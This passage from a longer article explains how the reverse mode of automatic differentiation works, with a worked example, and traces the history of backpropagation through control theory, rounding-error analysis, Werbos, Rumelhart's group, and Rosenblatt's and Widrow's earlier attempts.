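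| Node | Calculation | Value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | input | 2 | 15 × 3 = 45 |
| u₁ | input | 3 | 15 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 36 |
| u₂ | u₀ × u₁ | 6 | 1 × 9 + 6 × 1 = 15 |
| u₃ | u₁ + u₂ | 9 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
| u₄ | u₂ × u₃ | 54 | 1 |

We work out the values from top to bottom, then the sensitivities from bottom to top. A node's sensitivity, written ū, is how fast the final result changes when that node changes. Griewank's recursion is

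ūⱼ = Σ ūᵢ dᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over the successors i of node j, and dᵢⱼ is the local derivative, meaning how fast uᵢ changes if uⱼ changes and its other inputs stay fixed. For example, u₂ has two successors. It goes straight into u₄, where it is multiplied by 9, and this contributes 1 × 9. It also goes into u₃, which rises one for one with it and has a sensitivity of 6, and this contributes 6 × 1. The total is 15.

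The equation for hidden units is this recursion applied to a network. The local derivative of the next unit's sum with respect to the current unit's sum is the current unit's slope f′ times the connecting weight. The error signal is the sensitivity of the error measure with its sign reversed, because we want to reduce the error.

We could get the same answers by tracing every path from an input to the result, multiplying the local derivatives along each path, and adding up the products. For this graph that takes seven multiplications, while the recursion takes four. The gap widens quickly with depth. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each, 10^20 paths lead from each input to the output. The recursion avoids tracing them individually because a node's sensitivity already includes every path from that node to the output.

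### Why go backward?

A forward calculation can also share work between paths. In forward mode, we choose one input and track how fast each later number changes with it. If u₀ rises, u₂ and u₃ each rise three times as fast, so u₄ rises 3 × 9 + 6 × 3 = 45 times as fast. That agrees with the table, but we would need a second forward pass to find the 36 for u₁, while the single backward pass gave us both numbers.

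In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) explain that the computation required generally grows with the number of inputs in forward mode and with the number of outputs in reverse mode. Training a network means differentiating one number, the error, with respect to a huge number of weights, so reverse mode takes far less computation. Forward mode would be the better choice for finding how one input affects a thousand outputs.

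Most people would not try the backward order first. Baydin and colleagues mention that newcomers can find the reverse mode "mysterious". One explanation they give is that people usually learn the chain rule, the calculus rule for multiplying slopes along a sequence of steps, as a procedure that runs forward.

### The cost in time and memory

Estimating the slopes for n weights by nudging takes n + 1 runs of the network, one with the weights unchanged and one for each nudged weight. In reverse mode, the work relative to a single forward pass doesn't grow with the number of weights. Suppose one step of the forward pass multiplies a by b. The backward pass then multiplies the sensitivity of the product by b to get a's share, and by a to get b's share. The two passes together use three multiplications for each one in the forward pass. Griewank gives a ratio of exactly three for calculations built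 from additions and multiplications. For calculations in general, Baydin and colleagues give a guaranteed upper limit of six times as many operations as the original, with two to three times being typical.

In a network with a million weights, finding the slopes by nudging each weight in turn takes a million and one forward passes for each training example. *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, makes this comparison and estimates that backpropagation takes only about as much computation as two forward passes. That estimate counts the multiplications that carry errors back through the weights, but not those that turn each unit's error signal into slopes for its weights, so three is closer, though the difference hardly matters next to a million. For modern networks, *Calculus on Computational Graphs* (2015) puts the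 speed-up at as much as ten million times, the difference between a week of training and 200,000 years.

Baydin and colleagues also timed the methods on a formula for the energy of a mixed fluid. With one variable, the reverse mode was the slowest, taking 1.5 times as long as evaluating the formula itself, while nudging took 1.1 times as long. With 50 variables, nudging took 29 times as long as evaluating the formula, the forward mode 7.7 times, and the reverse mode 2.0 times. Nudging is also less accurate, because the function curves over a large nudge and rounding error obscures the effect of a tiny one. But Baydin and colleagues think the inaccuracy would be tolerable in neural networks, so the main objection to nudging is the time it takes.

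The reverse mode is fast, but it needs extra memory. In the fruit network, the backward pass needed both hidden units' outputs from the forward pass. In general, it needs the intermediate values in reverse order, so the simplest method stores all of them. A program that computes only the result can discard most of these values as it goes. Murray (2017), in course notes from the University of Edinburgh, warns that the memory required can be prohibitive.

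Programmers can reduce this memory use by checkpointing, which means storing only some of the values and recalculating the others when the backward pass reaches them. For a network of 100 layers, we might store the values of every tenth layer and recalculate those in between, ten layers at a time. We would then hold about 20 layers' values at once instead of 100, but would need roughly one extra forward pass.

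### The same recursion in continuous time

Control theorists work out how to steer systems that change over time, such as rockets. They want to know how a small change in the steering at each moment would affect the final outcome. Their adjoint method calculates these effects by starting at the end and working backward.

A savings account that pays 5% a year for ten years shows the connection. An extra pound in the account on the last day adds £1.00 to the final balance. An extra pound one year earlier adds £1.05, two years earlier £1.1025 (1.05 × 1.05), and at the start about £1.63. This is Griewank's recursion on a graph where each year's balance is a node with one successor, the next year's balance, and the local derivative is always 1.05.

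To get to continuous time, we make the steps shorter. Suppose the state of a system is u and it changes at a rate F(u). Over a short interval h, the state goes from u(t) to u(t) + h F(u(t)), so the local derivative is 1 + h F′(u(t)), where F′ is the slope of F. The recursion becomes

ū(t) = ū(t + h) × (1 + h F′(u(t)))

Rearranging it gives

(ū(t + h) − ū(t)) / h = −F′(u(t)) × ū(t + h)

and as h shrinks to zero, this turns into

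dū/dt = −F′(u) ū

which is the adjoint equation. We know ū at the final moment, since it's the slope of the outcome with respect to the final state, so we solve the equation backward from there. For an account that pays 5% interest continuously, it makes a pound at the start worth about 1.65 at the end. (Griewank prints the equation without the minus sign, which is how it would look if we measured time backward from the end.) If the state consists of several numbers, F′ becomes a table of slopes, but the argument is the same.

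The steering at each moment corresponds to the weights in one layer. To find its effect on the outcome, we multiply the outcome's sensitivity to the state at that moment by how strongly the steering affects the state. The practical trade-off is also the same. Griewank notes that the gradient takes at most about twice as much computation as the forward calculation, but that the simplest version has to store the system's whole history.

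Dreyfus (1990) shows in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* that training a neural network becomes a standard control problem in discrete steps if we join all the training examples into one large network. Control theorists had published the gradient formulas for such problems in the early 1960s, and Dreyfus says neural-network researchers rediscovered them.

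### Five parts of one discovery

Even if the formulas already existed in control theory, neural-network researchers needed more than them to train a hidden layer. We can separate the discovery into five parts.

1. The units need a smooth, nonlinear response. A threshold unit gives the recursion no useful slope to work with. A unit that only adds has a slope, but a hidden layer of such units is pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. LibreTexts' *Empiricism and Internal Representations* traces the revival of neural networks in the 1980s to a solution of the credit assignment problem, and explains that a continuous, nonlinear unit was what let researchers apply calculus to it.

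2. Someone has to derive the backward recursion. The chain rule dates from the seventeenth century, and Neural Networks and Deep Learning describes one route from it to backpropagation as tedious but not demanding "extraordinary insight", apart from one clever step. That is easier to say when you know where the algebra is going. The same chapter imagines an early researcher who tries the chain rule, finds the algebra discouraging, and falls back on nudging. Widrow really did nudge weights for years, and he had only one layer to differentiate.

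3. Someone has to notice that the recursion is cheap. It has other uses, so this doesn't follow automatically. The sensitivity of 15 in the table also tells us that a rounding error of 0.01 in u₂ would shift the final result by about 0.15. Seppo Linnainmaa derived the recursion to study errors of this kind and, according to Griewank, didn't promote it as a cheap way to calculate gradients. As late as 1982, the optimisation researcher Philip Wolfe was still correcting the "common misconception" that a function and its gradient together cost about n + 1 times as much as the function alone.

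4. Someone has to apply it to the weights of a network. We normally think of the fruit counts as the inputs and the weights as part of the machinery. For training, we hold the counts fixed and treat the weights as the inputs to the calculation. This is a small step for anyone who knows about both networks and the reverse mode, but engineers also used the reverse mode to design circuits and model chemical processes, where the question of training a network didn't come up.

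5. Someone has to show that hidden layers then learn something useful. Calculus can't tell us whether training will get stuck, or whether the hidden units will end up doing anything helpful. In their shorter 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues say that the ability to create useful new features is what separates backpropagation from simpler methods such as the perceptron procedure.

In their longer account, Rumelhart and colleagues separate two of these parts. They describe the efficient calculation of the slopes as their main theoretical contribution, and the finding that networks rarely get stuck as their main empirical one.

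In their experiments, they trained a network hundreds of times to tell whether two binary inputs differ. One run solved the problem after 558 sweeps through the four possible patterns. Only two runs got stuck. In the one they describe, the network still output 0.5, midway between yes and no, for two patterns after 6,587 presentations of each, and further training only made the weights larger.

In another experiment, a network learned to detect whether the number of 1s among four binary inputs was odd. After training, the number of hidden units that came on matched the number of 0s in the input, although no one had programmed them to count. A third network learned to reproduce eight different patterns after passing them through three hidden units. Training gave each pattern its own code, and some codes used 0.5 as well as 0 and 1.

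These are good demonstrations that hidden units can form useful internal codes. But the tasks were tiny, and the training data for all three included every possible pattern, so they don't show how a network handles cases it hasn't seen.

The demonstration networks were also small enough that the reverse mode was convenient but not necessary. The network that solved the two-input problem in 558 sweeps had seven adjustable numbers, so estimating the gradient by nudging each one in turn would have taken eight forward passes per pattern, while backpropagation takes the equivalent of about three. Anyone with smooth units and a little more computer time could have run that demonstration without knowing the backward recursion.

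People could discover some parts of backpropagation without the others, so claims to have discovered it first usually rest on different parts. One person can claim priority for publishing the recursion in a study of rounding errors, and another for first training a hidden layer with it, even if they agree on all the dates.

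## Who discovered backpropagation, and by what routes?

Between 1960 and 1987, about a dozen people or groups derived the backward recursion. Most were working on problems outside neural networks: choosing flight paths, modeling chemical plants, designing circuits or tracking rounding errors. Some dated their discovery in interviews decades later, so publication dates are usually more reliable than discovery dates.

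### Flight paths, chemical plants and circuits

Control theorists wanted to solve problems such as how to steer a rocket as high as possible on a fixed supply of fuel. The adjoint method let them improve the steering for every moment of the flight at once, instead of adjusting one setting at a time.

Henry Kelley published a gradient method for flight problems in 1960, in *Gradient Theory of Optimal Flight Paths*. The Chessprogramming wiki's bibliography also lists a 1961 paper by Arthur Bryson, from a Harvard symposium on computers, on a gradient method for "multi-stage allocation processes". In such a process, someone makes a decision at each stage, and the next stage starts from the result. A layered neural network has the same form, with layers as the stages and weights as the decisions.

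According to the Chessprogramming wiki, this early work drew on dynamic programming, a way of planning a series of decisions by working backward from the last one. Control theorists were therefore already used to starting at the end. In a 1961 paper for the RAND Corporation, Stuart Dreyfus simplified the derivation by using only the chain rule. Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* dates the published version to 1962 and calls it elegant.

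In *Who invented backpropagation?*, Schmidhuber (2014) names Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus among the earliest pioneers of the method, based on the original papers and conversations with pioneers. But in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) treats their work as a precursor, for two reasons. Their methods passed sensitivities only from one stage to the one before it and did not handle links that skip a stage. They also used the full table of slopes between two stages, even if most of the entries were zero. If each stage has 100 numbers and each number depends on only three from the stage before, the table has 10,000 entries, of which only 300 can be nonzero.

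The control theorists applied their formula to rockets, but it could also have trained an ordinary layered network despite both limits. In such a network, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, so the table has no zeros to skip, and no connection jumps over a layer. Even if a connection did skip a layer, the calculation could carry the number through the intermediate stage unchanged.

Dreyfus came closest to neural networks in 1973, when, according to Schmidhuber's critique, he used these gradients to adjust the weights of controllers. Dreyfus explained the connection to neural-network training in 1990, 29 years after his RAND paper. Control engineers have since claimed the discovery for their field. The American Automatic Control Council's short biography *Arthur E. Bryson Jr* credits Bryson and Kelley with pioneering an early version of backpropagation.

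Chemical engineers found the reverse mode in the same decade. Griewank reports that Ostrovskii discovered it around 1965 and used it on models of chemical processes, but he and his colleagues did not publish it until 1971. They also suggested recalculating some intermediate values to save memory, as programmers now do with checkpointing. People rarely worry about memory until they have tried a method on a large problem, so this group had probably done so.

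Gary Hachtel, Robert Brayton and Fred Gustavson wanted to improve electronic circuits whose voltages and currents change over time. They took the adjoint equation from control theory, divided time into small steps and computed gradients backward through the steps. Griewank places this work in the 1960s, although the paper he cites dates from 1971. He thinks it may be the first work in which the connection between the adjoint method and the reverse mode is visible. The phrase "network design" in the paper's title refers to electrical networks.

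### Linnainmaa's rounding errors

Seppo Linnainmaa joined the first computer science class at the University of Helsinki in 1967. The university had few computer science courses, so he mostly studied mathematics. He studied optimisation, where gradients are most useful, but it did not particularly interest him, and he chose rounding errors for his master's thesis.

A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so it rounds the result of almost every step. In a long calculation, thousands of tiny errors can add up, cancel out or grow. Linnainmaa wanted to know how far off the final result might be. The error in the final result depends on the size of each rounding error and on the step's sensitivity, meaning how strongly an error there affects the final result.

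The five-node calculation that illustrated the reverse mode had values of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 54, with sensitivities of 45, 36, 15, 6 and 1. If rounding can put each value off by one part in 10,000, the first input could be off by 0.0002, which would shift the result by 45 × 0.0002 = 0.009. The shifts from all five values add up to about 0.04, so even if all the errors push in the same direction, the result of 54 is off by less than a tenth of one percent.

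A backward calculation is a natural fit for this problem because there is one final result and a separate source of error at every step, and training a network has the same structure.

Linnainmaa told Griewank that the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park in 1970. Researchers in Helsinki had to go to Copenhagen for heavy computing jobs, which may be why he was there. His method covered any calculation made of arithmetic and standard functions such as sines and logarithms, however the steps were connected. It had neither limit that Schmidhuber finds in the control theorists' versions. His thesis also included a FORTRAN program.

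He also seems to have understood that the backward order reduces computation, since Griewank credits him with suggesting it for calculations with many inputs and few outputs. But he presented the method as a tool for studying errors, in a thesis written in Finnish, and published some of the results in English only in 1976. Yuxi Liu, whose history of backpropagation is based largely on interviews with its discoverers, found almost no citations of the thesis before the 2010s. The English paper was cited more and may have influenced later work on calculating derivatives by computer.

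Linnainmaa received Helsinki's first doctorate in computer science in 1974. He later moved into artificial intelligence, at first simulating and optimising transport systems. His method drew little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

### Programmers and mathematicians find it again

Bernt Speelpenning, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, came to the reverse mode through compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions. Bill Gear had asked him to generate efficient code for Jacobians, which Gear wanted for solving a difficult class of equations. A Jacobian is the full table of slopes for a calculation with several outputs. Like a good compiler, the backward recursion avoids repeating work when computing derivatives. Speelpenning finished his thesis in January 1980.

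The reverse mode doesn't always help with the task Speelpenning had been given. Griewank gives the example of a function that combines all its inputs into one number, takes its sine and multiplies the result by a different constant for each output. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, evaluating the function takes about 200 multiplications, but the Jacobian has 10,000 entries. No method can compute 10,000 different numbers in a small multiple of 200 operations.

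In 1983 Walter Baur and Volker Strassen published the method for functions built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Many computer scientists still name the reverse mode after them. A year later a group that included Yurii Nesterov extended the result to functions built from any set of component functions whose gradients take little computation.

In the summer of 1987, when Griewank had just arrived at Argonne National Laboratory, his colleague Jorge Moré challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be calculated with about as much computation as the function itself. While working on the challenge, Griewank rediscovered the reverse mode, which shows that no ordinary smooth function fits that description.

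Griewank reinvented backpropagation in 1987, a year after the paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams appeared in *Nature*. Liu writes that the paper became so popular that nobody would need to reinvent the method again. But a paper in *Nature* could make the method famous among people who worked on networks without helping an expert in optimisation who had a different name for the problem.

### Amari's gradient descent

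The earliest candidate from neural-network research is Shun'ichi Amari, who in 1967 proposed training all the layers of a network together by gradient descent. Schmidhuber reports that Amari and his student Saito trained a five-layer network in which two layers could learn. The network formed useful internal representations and learned to separate groups of patterns that a single unit could not.

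Whether Amari discovered backpropagation depends on how we define it. Gradient descent uses the slopes of the error but doesn't specify how to calculate them. One way is to nudge each weight and measure how the error changes. Schmidhuber therefore credits Amari with deep learning by gradient descent, and Linnainmaa with backpropagation. Rumelhart gave Amari more credit in a 1995 interview that Liu quotes. He accepted that Amari had made an independent discovery in the late 1960s, but said that Amari "didn't do anything with it".

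In a small network, there is little difference between working out the slopes directly and using backpropagation. Each hidden unit in the fruit network has only one connection to the estimated price, so the slope for one of unit A's weights is the product of the error, A's output weight of 3, A's slope of 0.25, and the input. Backpropagation multiplies the same factors. Its recursion saves a lot of work only when paths branch and rejoin across many layers, so Amari could have had the right formulas for his network without an efficient general method.

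### Werbos, from Freud to political forecasting

Paul Werbos wanted a mathematical model of intelligence. In a 1993 interview quoted by Liu, he said that before he went to Harvard, he started with the idea that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. He gave up this idea because such a rule measures correlations, which mislead when there are several inputs.

Suppose pears are free at the fruit stall, but customers who buy many apples usually take more pears too. The number of pears then tends to rise with the bill, so a rule based on correlation would wrongly put a price on pears. An error-correcting rule can avoid this mistake because bags with the same number of apples cost the same however many pears they hold.

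Werbos found his alternative in Sigmund Freud's ideas. In Werbos's paraphrase, Freud believed that if A causes B, an association develops from A to B. An emotional charge on B then flows back to A, in proportion to the charge and to the strength of the association. Werbos set out to translate this into mathematics and published an article on the project in 1968.

The translation comes close to the equation for a hidden unit. In the fruit network, the charge on the output is the error of 1.00 and the association from unit A has a strength of 3, so A receives a charge of 3. Multiplying this by A's slope of 0.25 gives its error signal of 0.75. Freud's picture includes the backward flow and the weighting, but the slope and the reason for adding up the charges from several units come from calculus.

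It is hard to know how much of the discovery came from Freud. Werbos gave this explanation decades later, and he had also studied mathematical physics, with decision and control as a second subject, for his 1969 master's degree. He could have taken the idea from psychoanalysis and the tools from control theory. The 1968 article does at least show that he was already interested in Freud by then.

By about 1971 Werbos had what he called a "little method for adapting multilayer perceptrons", or networks with hidden layers. His Harvard instructors refused it as a paper for a computing course. One of them was Yu-Chi Ho, a former doctoral student of Bryson's. Werbos later simplified the method and gave the units a response made of straight segments, which has a usable slope everywhere except at the corners. His thesis committee now agreed that it would work but considered it too simple for a doctorate.

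The political scientist Karl Deutsch gave Werbos the application he needed. By Deutsch's count, ten graduate students had failed to fit his theory of nationalism to his historical data. Werbos used a forecasting model in which each year's prediction depended partly on the error in the previous one, so a small change in one of the model's parameters affected every later forecast. The standard fitting method was too slow, so Werbos programmed the backward calculation, which went through the years from last to first and found all the slopes in one pass.

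It worked, and he received his doctorate in 1974. By his account, the method was first published in the manual for a statistics package at MIT, where he had programmed it. The manual listed him as the second of three authors. Later, at a party at MIT, he heard a rumour about a technique that gave all the derivatives in a single pass.

Few people outside that circle noticed. In the spring of 1975 Werbos lent his thesis, *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*, to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, who let it get buried under other papers. Kanal later wondered whether he would have read it if the title had mentioned training multilayer neural networks. In 1978 Werbos and a co-author described the method's uses in a journal, but they had to cut the appendix that explained how to carry it out because of page limits. He then applied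 the method to a natural gas model at the US Department of Energy, which did not let him publish the work for years.

Werbos published the application of backpropagation to neural networks in 1982. Griewank says the same paper compared the forward and reverse modes for systems that change in steps and considered how parallel computers would affect the comparison. Liu says that network researchers quickly took up the method from there. But Rumelhart, through whom the method most famously reached the field, said in the 1995 interview that he had known nothing about Werbos's work.

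In a later review, Werbos stresses that many uses of backpropagation do not involve neural networks. His own first working application, for example, was a forecast of national politics.

### Rumelhart's generalised delta rule

David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, became interested in neural networks at a conference in June 1979. On a train journey he decided to spend five years finding out what they could do. He, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton planned to meet every day for six months to read the literature.

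He therefore started much closer to the goal than Werbos had. He knew from Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* that networks needed hidden layers, and that a way to train them was missing. He knew that Frank Rosenblatt had tried to send error signals back through the layers without a principled way to calculate them. He also knew the delta rule, which worked for a single layer.

Rumelhart first treated the hidden units as linear, so that each just passed on its weighted sum. In a linear network, a change in a hidden unit's sum affects the output in proportion to the connecting weight. Unit A's share of the error is then 3 × 1.00 = 3, the same product that Werbos had found in Freud. Rumelhart then put the S-shaped function back. A smooth curve looks like a straight line close up, so he could keep the linear calculation and multiply by the slope of the curve at that point. He called the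 result the generalised delta rule.

Liu describes Rumelhart's route to gradient descent as long and almost accidental, taken without thinking about gradients. Rumelhart's own account doesn't quite support that, because he recalled computing "the derivatives as if they were linear", which means he was already doing calculus on the network. He may not have seen the delta rule as one case of a general method. If he had started from that view, extending the rule to hidden layers would have been a direct application of the chain rule.

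Rumelhart had backpropagation in 1982 but did little with it at first. It needed over 1,000 steps to learn, and Hinton doubted that it would work. At a 1983 meeting in Pittsburgh, Rumelhart had slides ready for two talks, one on backpropagation and one on a different learning method, and he chose to give the second. Terrence Sejnowski, a co-organiser of the meeting, tried backpropagation after Rumelhart showed it to him. He found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine, the rival method he and Hinton had developed.

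Rumelhart and Hinton returned to backpropagation around 1984. With Ronald Williams, they issued the longer of their two accounts as a technical report in September 1985. In the interview, Rumelhart thought the shorter *Nature* paper also dated from that autumn, but the journal received it on 1 May 1986 and published it on 9 October. His memory was off by about half a year after only ten years. Other dates that rest on memory alone, including his date of 1982 and Werbos's of 1971, may be off by at least as much.

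In the *Nature* paper, Rumelhart and colleagues note that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently discovered variants of the procedure. Parker described his in *Learning Logic*, a 1985 report from an MIT centre for computing in economics and management. LeCun presented his at a conference in France the same year. A 1986 paper by LeCun has "threshold network" in its title, which suggests that he started from the older kind of unit.

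Hinton has rejected credit for discovering backpropagation, though many people attribute it to him. In a 2020 post quoted by Synced (2020), he called press reports that he had invented it "completely wrong".

### What the 1986 experiments added

Rumelhart and colleagues found that networks could solve small logical puzzles, such as detecting symmetry or telling whether two inputs differ. The *Nature* paper also includes an experiment with family trees, which is closer to how people now use neural networks.

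They drew up one English and one Italian family, each with 12 members and the same structure. They then listed all 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer", using 12 relationships such as father, wife and niece. The network received the first person and the relationship and had to turn on the output unit for the second person, or for both people if there were two right answers. They trained the network on 100 of the facts and held back the other four.

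Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed who was English, who was old or who was related to whom. The 24 units for people fed only six hidden units, too few for the network to reserve one for each person. The 12 units for relationships fed another six. Both groups fed a central layer of 12, which led through six more hidden units to 24 outputs.

After 1,500 sweeps through the facts, Rumelhart and colleagues examined the six units that described people. One responded mainly to whether a person was English or Italian, and most of the others did not respond to nationality. Another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. No one had given the network these categories; it learned them because they helped reduce the error.

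These categories also let the network apply what it learned about one family to the other. An English person and the matching Italian had similar descriptions in the hidden layer, so learning a fact about one also changed the network's answers about the other. The network got all four missing facts right.

Four cases make a very small test. A network guessing at random among 24 people would have had about a 1 in 330,000 chance of getting all four right, so this one had certainly learned something. But nationality, generation and sex narrow any answer down to three people at most, so someone who knew only those would have at least a 1 in 81 chance of guessing all four correctly. The inspection of the hidden units is therefore stronger evidence than the score.

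The experiment also benefited from backpropagation's speed. The network had about 630 adjustable numbers, counting connections and thresholds, so if training had taken a day with backpropagation, nudging each number separately would have taken about seven months.

Rumelhart and colleagues also extended the procedure from layered networks to networks whose connections form loops. If such a network runs for three steps, we can draw it as a network with three layers of connections, one for each step, and give every layer the same weights. Backpropagation then works as before, except that the copies of each weight must change together. Control theorists had instead started with systems that change over time and treated each moment as a stage.

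Sejnowski soon used backpropagation to train NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. It had 18,629 weights, and people warned him that it would memorise its training examples and fail on new words. Liu reports that it handled new material well, and it appeared on prime-time television. Its success on new material was much better evidence that hidden layers could learn something of practical use than the earlier result, which rested on four facts about two imaginary families.

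### An unconfirmed claim from the Soviet Union

*Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI revolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Alexander Galushkin discovered backpropagation. His book *Synthesis of Multi-Layer Pattern Recognition Systems* appeared in Moscow in 1974. According to the post, the book derives the backward calculation for any number of hidden layers and applies it to small networks with S-shaped units. The post also mentions papers from 1972 and 1973 on training hidden layers, by Galushkin and two colleagues.

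If this is accurate, Galushkin published the application to networks about eight years before Werbos. But the post lists only Galushkin's own book as a source, and the post contains obvious mistakes. It places Werbos's thesis two years before the work of Rumelhart and Hinton, when the gap was twelve years. It also describes Werbos's discovery as independent, but elsewhere claims that a gap of six months "rules out independent discovery". Such a short gap makes independent discovery more likely, because a Russian book with a print run of 8,000 had very little time to reach a Harvard student who was finishing his thesis.

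The claim that Galushkin discovered backpropagation is plausible, but no scholarly source found so far supports it. Griewank's history includes several little-known discoverers but not Galushkin, and Liu doesn't mention him either. Both histories rely heavily on people whom Western researchers could telephone or interview, so his absence doesn't show that the claim is false. Someone who reads Russian could settle much of the question by checking the derivation in the 1974 book.

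### Who had which parts

The table lists people and groups by approximate date of discovery and marks which of the five parts of backpropagation each had. A dash means they were not working with neural units, so the part about smooth units does not apply. A question mark means there is too little evidence to decide. The entries for Ostrovskii, Hachtel, Speelpenning, and Baur and Strassen depend mainly on Griewank's account of their work.

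Only Rumelhart's group clearly had all five parts. Werbos had four of them about a decade earlier, but had not shown that hidden layers learn something useful.

| Who and when | Smooth units | Backward recursion | Saw that it was cheap | Applied it to network weights | Showed useful hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley, Bryson and Dreyfus, 1960–62 | – | yes, stage by stage | probably | no | no |
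| Ostrovskii and colleagues, about 1965, published 1971 | – | yes | probably | no | no |
| Hachtel and colleagues, 1960s, published 1971 | – | yes | probably | no | no |
| Amari, 1967 | yes | disputed | ? | yes | on a small scale |
| Linnainmaa, 1970 | – | yes | yes, but did not promote it | no | no |
| Werbos, about 1971, thesis 1974, networks 1982 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Speelpenning, 1980 | – | yes | yes | no | no |
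| Rumelhart, 1982, published 1985–86 with Hinton and Williams | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Baur and Strassen, 1983 | – | yes | yes | no | no |
| Parker, 1985 | ? | yes, a variant | ? | yes | ? |
| LeCun, 1985 | ? | yes, a variant | ? | yes | ? |
| Griewank, 1987 | – | yes | yes | no | no |

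## Why did early neural-network researchers miss it, and how long did the search take?

Frank Rosenblatt and Bernard Widrow both tried to train hidden layers in the early 1960s, about twenty years before Rumelhart succeeded. Both knew which problem they were stuck on. Rosenblatt called his method a "back-propagating error correction procedure", but it lacked the calculation now called backpropagation.

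### Rosenblatt's back-propagating procedure

Rosenblatt's standard perceptron had a layer of sensory units, a hidden layer and an output layer. The weights into the hidden layer never changed, so the machine learned only by adjusting the weights into its output units. Rosenblatt (1962) then considered what would happen if the hidden layer could learn as well.

One can find which hidden units should be on by searching every possible state of the hidden layer for one that allows a solution, but Rosenblatt thought this evaded the real issue. He required a hidden unit's error to depend only on local information: the signals at that unit, the weights on its outgoing connections, and the errors of the units it feeds.

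Backpropagation meets the same requirement, so Rosenblatt had listed the right ingredients, but he combined them differently. The version he tested went as follows.

1. Show a pattern and adjust the weights into any output unit that gives the wrong answer. If this corrects the answer, go on to the next pattern.
2. If an output is still wrong, set each hidden unit's error to 0 and check its connection to each wrong output unit.
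   - If the hidden unit is on and pushes that output the wrong way, subtract 1 from its error with probability p₁.
   - If the hidden unit is off but would push that output the right way, add 1 with probability p₂.
   - If the hidden unit is off and would push that output the wrong way, or has a weight of zero, add 1 with probability p₃.
3. If a hidden unit's error ends up above 0, raise the weights on all its active incoming connections by a fixed amount. If it ends up below 0, lower them by the same amount.

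Suppose a network should label a bag of fruit "expensive" but labels it "cheap". Hidden unit A has a weight of 3 to the "expensive" output, and hidden unit B has a weight of −1. The procedure tends to turn A on if it is off, and to turn B off if it is on. Backpropagation would also push A's activation up and B's down.

Rosenblatt's procedure uses only the sign of each outgoing weight, so it treats a weight of 3 the same as a weight of 0.01. Suppose two outputs are wrong by the same amount, and an active hidden unit pushes one strongly in the right direction and the other slightly in the wrong direction. Keeping the unit on does much more good than harm, but the procedure ignores the strong helpful connection and, because of the weak harmful one, lowers the unit's incoming weights with probability p₁.

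The third probability seems counterproductive, since it turns on units that would make the error worse. Rosenblatt included it so that some hidden units would turn on even when all the outgoing weights started wrong, and so that the network wouldn't permanently lose units that might be useful later.

He made the procedure random because he had proved that a fixed rule using only local information can fail. His example had two sensory, two hidden and two output units. If all the weights start equal, the two hidden units always receive the same corrections and stay identical, although the task requires them to differ. Random decisions can make them differ. However, the proof depends on equal starting weights, and Rumelhart's group later avoided the problem by starting with small random ones.

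Rosenblatt also proved that, with probability 1, his procedure would eventually find a solution, provided that one existed, every pattern kept coming back, and the output weights stayed within limits. But he pointed out that changing every weight at random until the errors stopped would also succeed eventually, and his proof gives no useful limit on the waiting time.

Simulations by a colleague, Kesler, were more informative. The networks had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Learning got worse if the hidden weights changed too readily, because the hidden layer kept changing while the output weights were still adapting to it. One comparison used networks with 20 hidden units, each with either four or 50 incoming connections. The networks with 50 connections per unit did worse while the hidden layer was fixed, but overtook the others once their hidden weights could change. With four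 connections per unit, training the hidden layer made little difference.

So the procedure could improve a hidden layer on a small task. But Rosenblatt admitted that he had no quantitative theory of how such networks would perform, so he could only adjust the three probabilities by trial and error.

### Widrow's MADALINE

Widrow's group joined several ADALINEs into a network called MADALINE, for "many ADALINEs". The ADALINEs formed a first layer with adjustable weights. Their outputs of +1 or −1 went to a fixed second layer, such as a unit that outputs the majority answer.

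Widrow and Lehr explain the learning rule with five ADALINEs and a majority unit. Suppose the raw sums are 0.8, 0.3, −0.2, −0.9 and −1.4. Three are negative, so the network outputs −1. If the right answer is +1, reversing the output of any one of those three ADALINEs would correct the network. The rule picks the one at −0.2, which needs the smallest change, and trains it towards +1 with the delta rule. If four sums were negative, the rule would pick the two ADALINEs with negative sums closest to zero.

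This solves the credit assignment problem in a special case, where the designers know what the second layer does and can work out which changes in the first layer would correct the output. Making the smallest such change does the least damage to what the network has learned. Over time, different ADALINEs come to handle different patterns.

The rule worked well in simulations, but training could get stuck at a poor solution. Ridgway also found that showing the patterns in a repeating order could make the weights cycle without ever settling.

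The reasoning gets much harder if the second layer can learn too. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a procedure that Widrow published for this case in 1962. The procedure reverses as few first-layer units as possible to correct the outputs, and adjusts the second layer only if no combination of reversals works. Widrow reported success with three ADALINEs in the first layer and one in the second. Three units give only seven combinations to try, but 30 give more than a billion, so a large network would need a shortcut.

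Widrow's group tested larger networks and many variants without finding a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried". In another interview, which Liu quotes, he said they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

By about 1965 Widrow had found a more rewarding use for the delta rule. He connected a single ADALINE, without its threshold, to an antenna, and it learned to reduce the antenna's sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal. This worked reliably, and he could prove mathematically that it would. He largely stopped working on neural networks.

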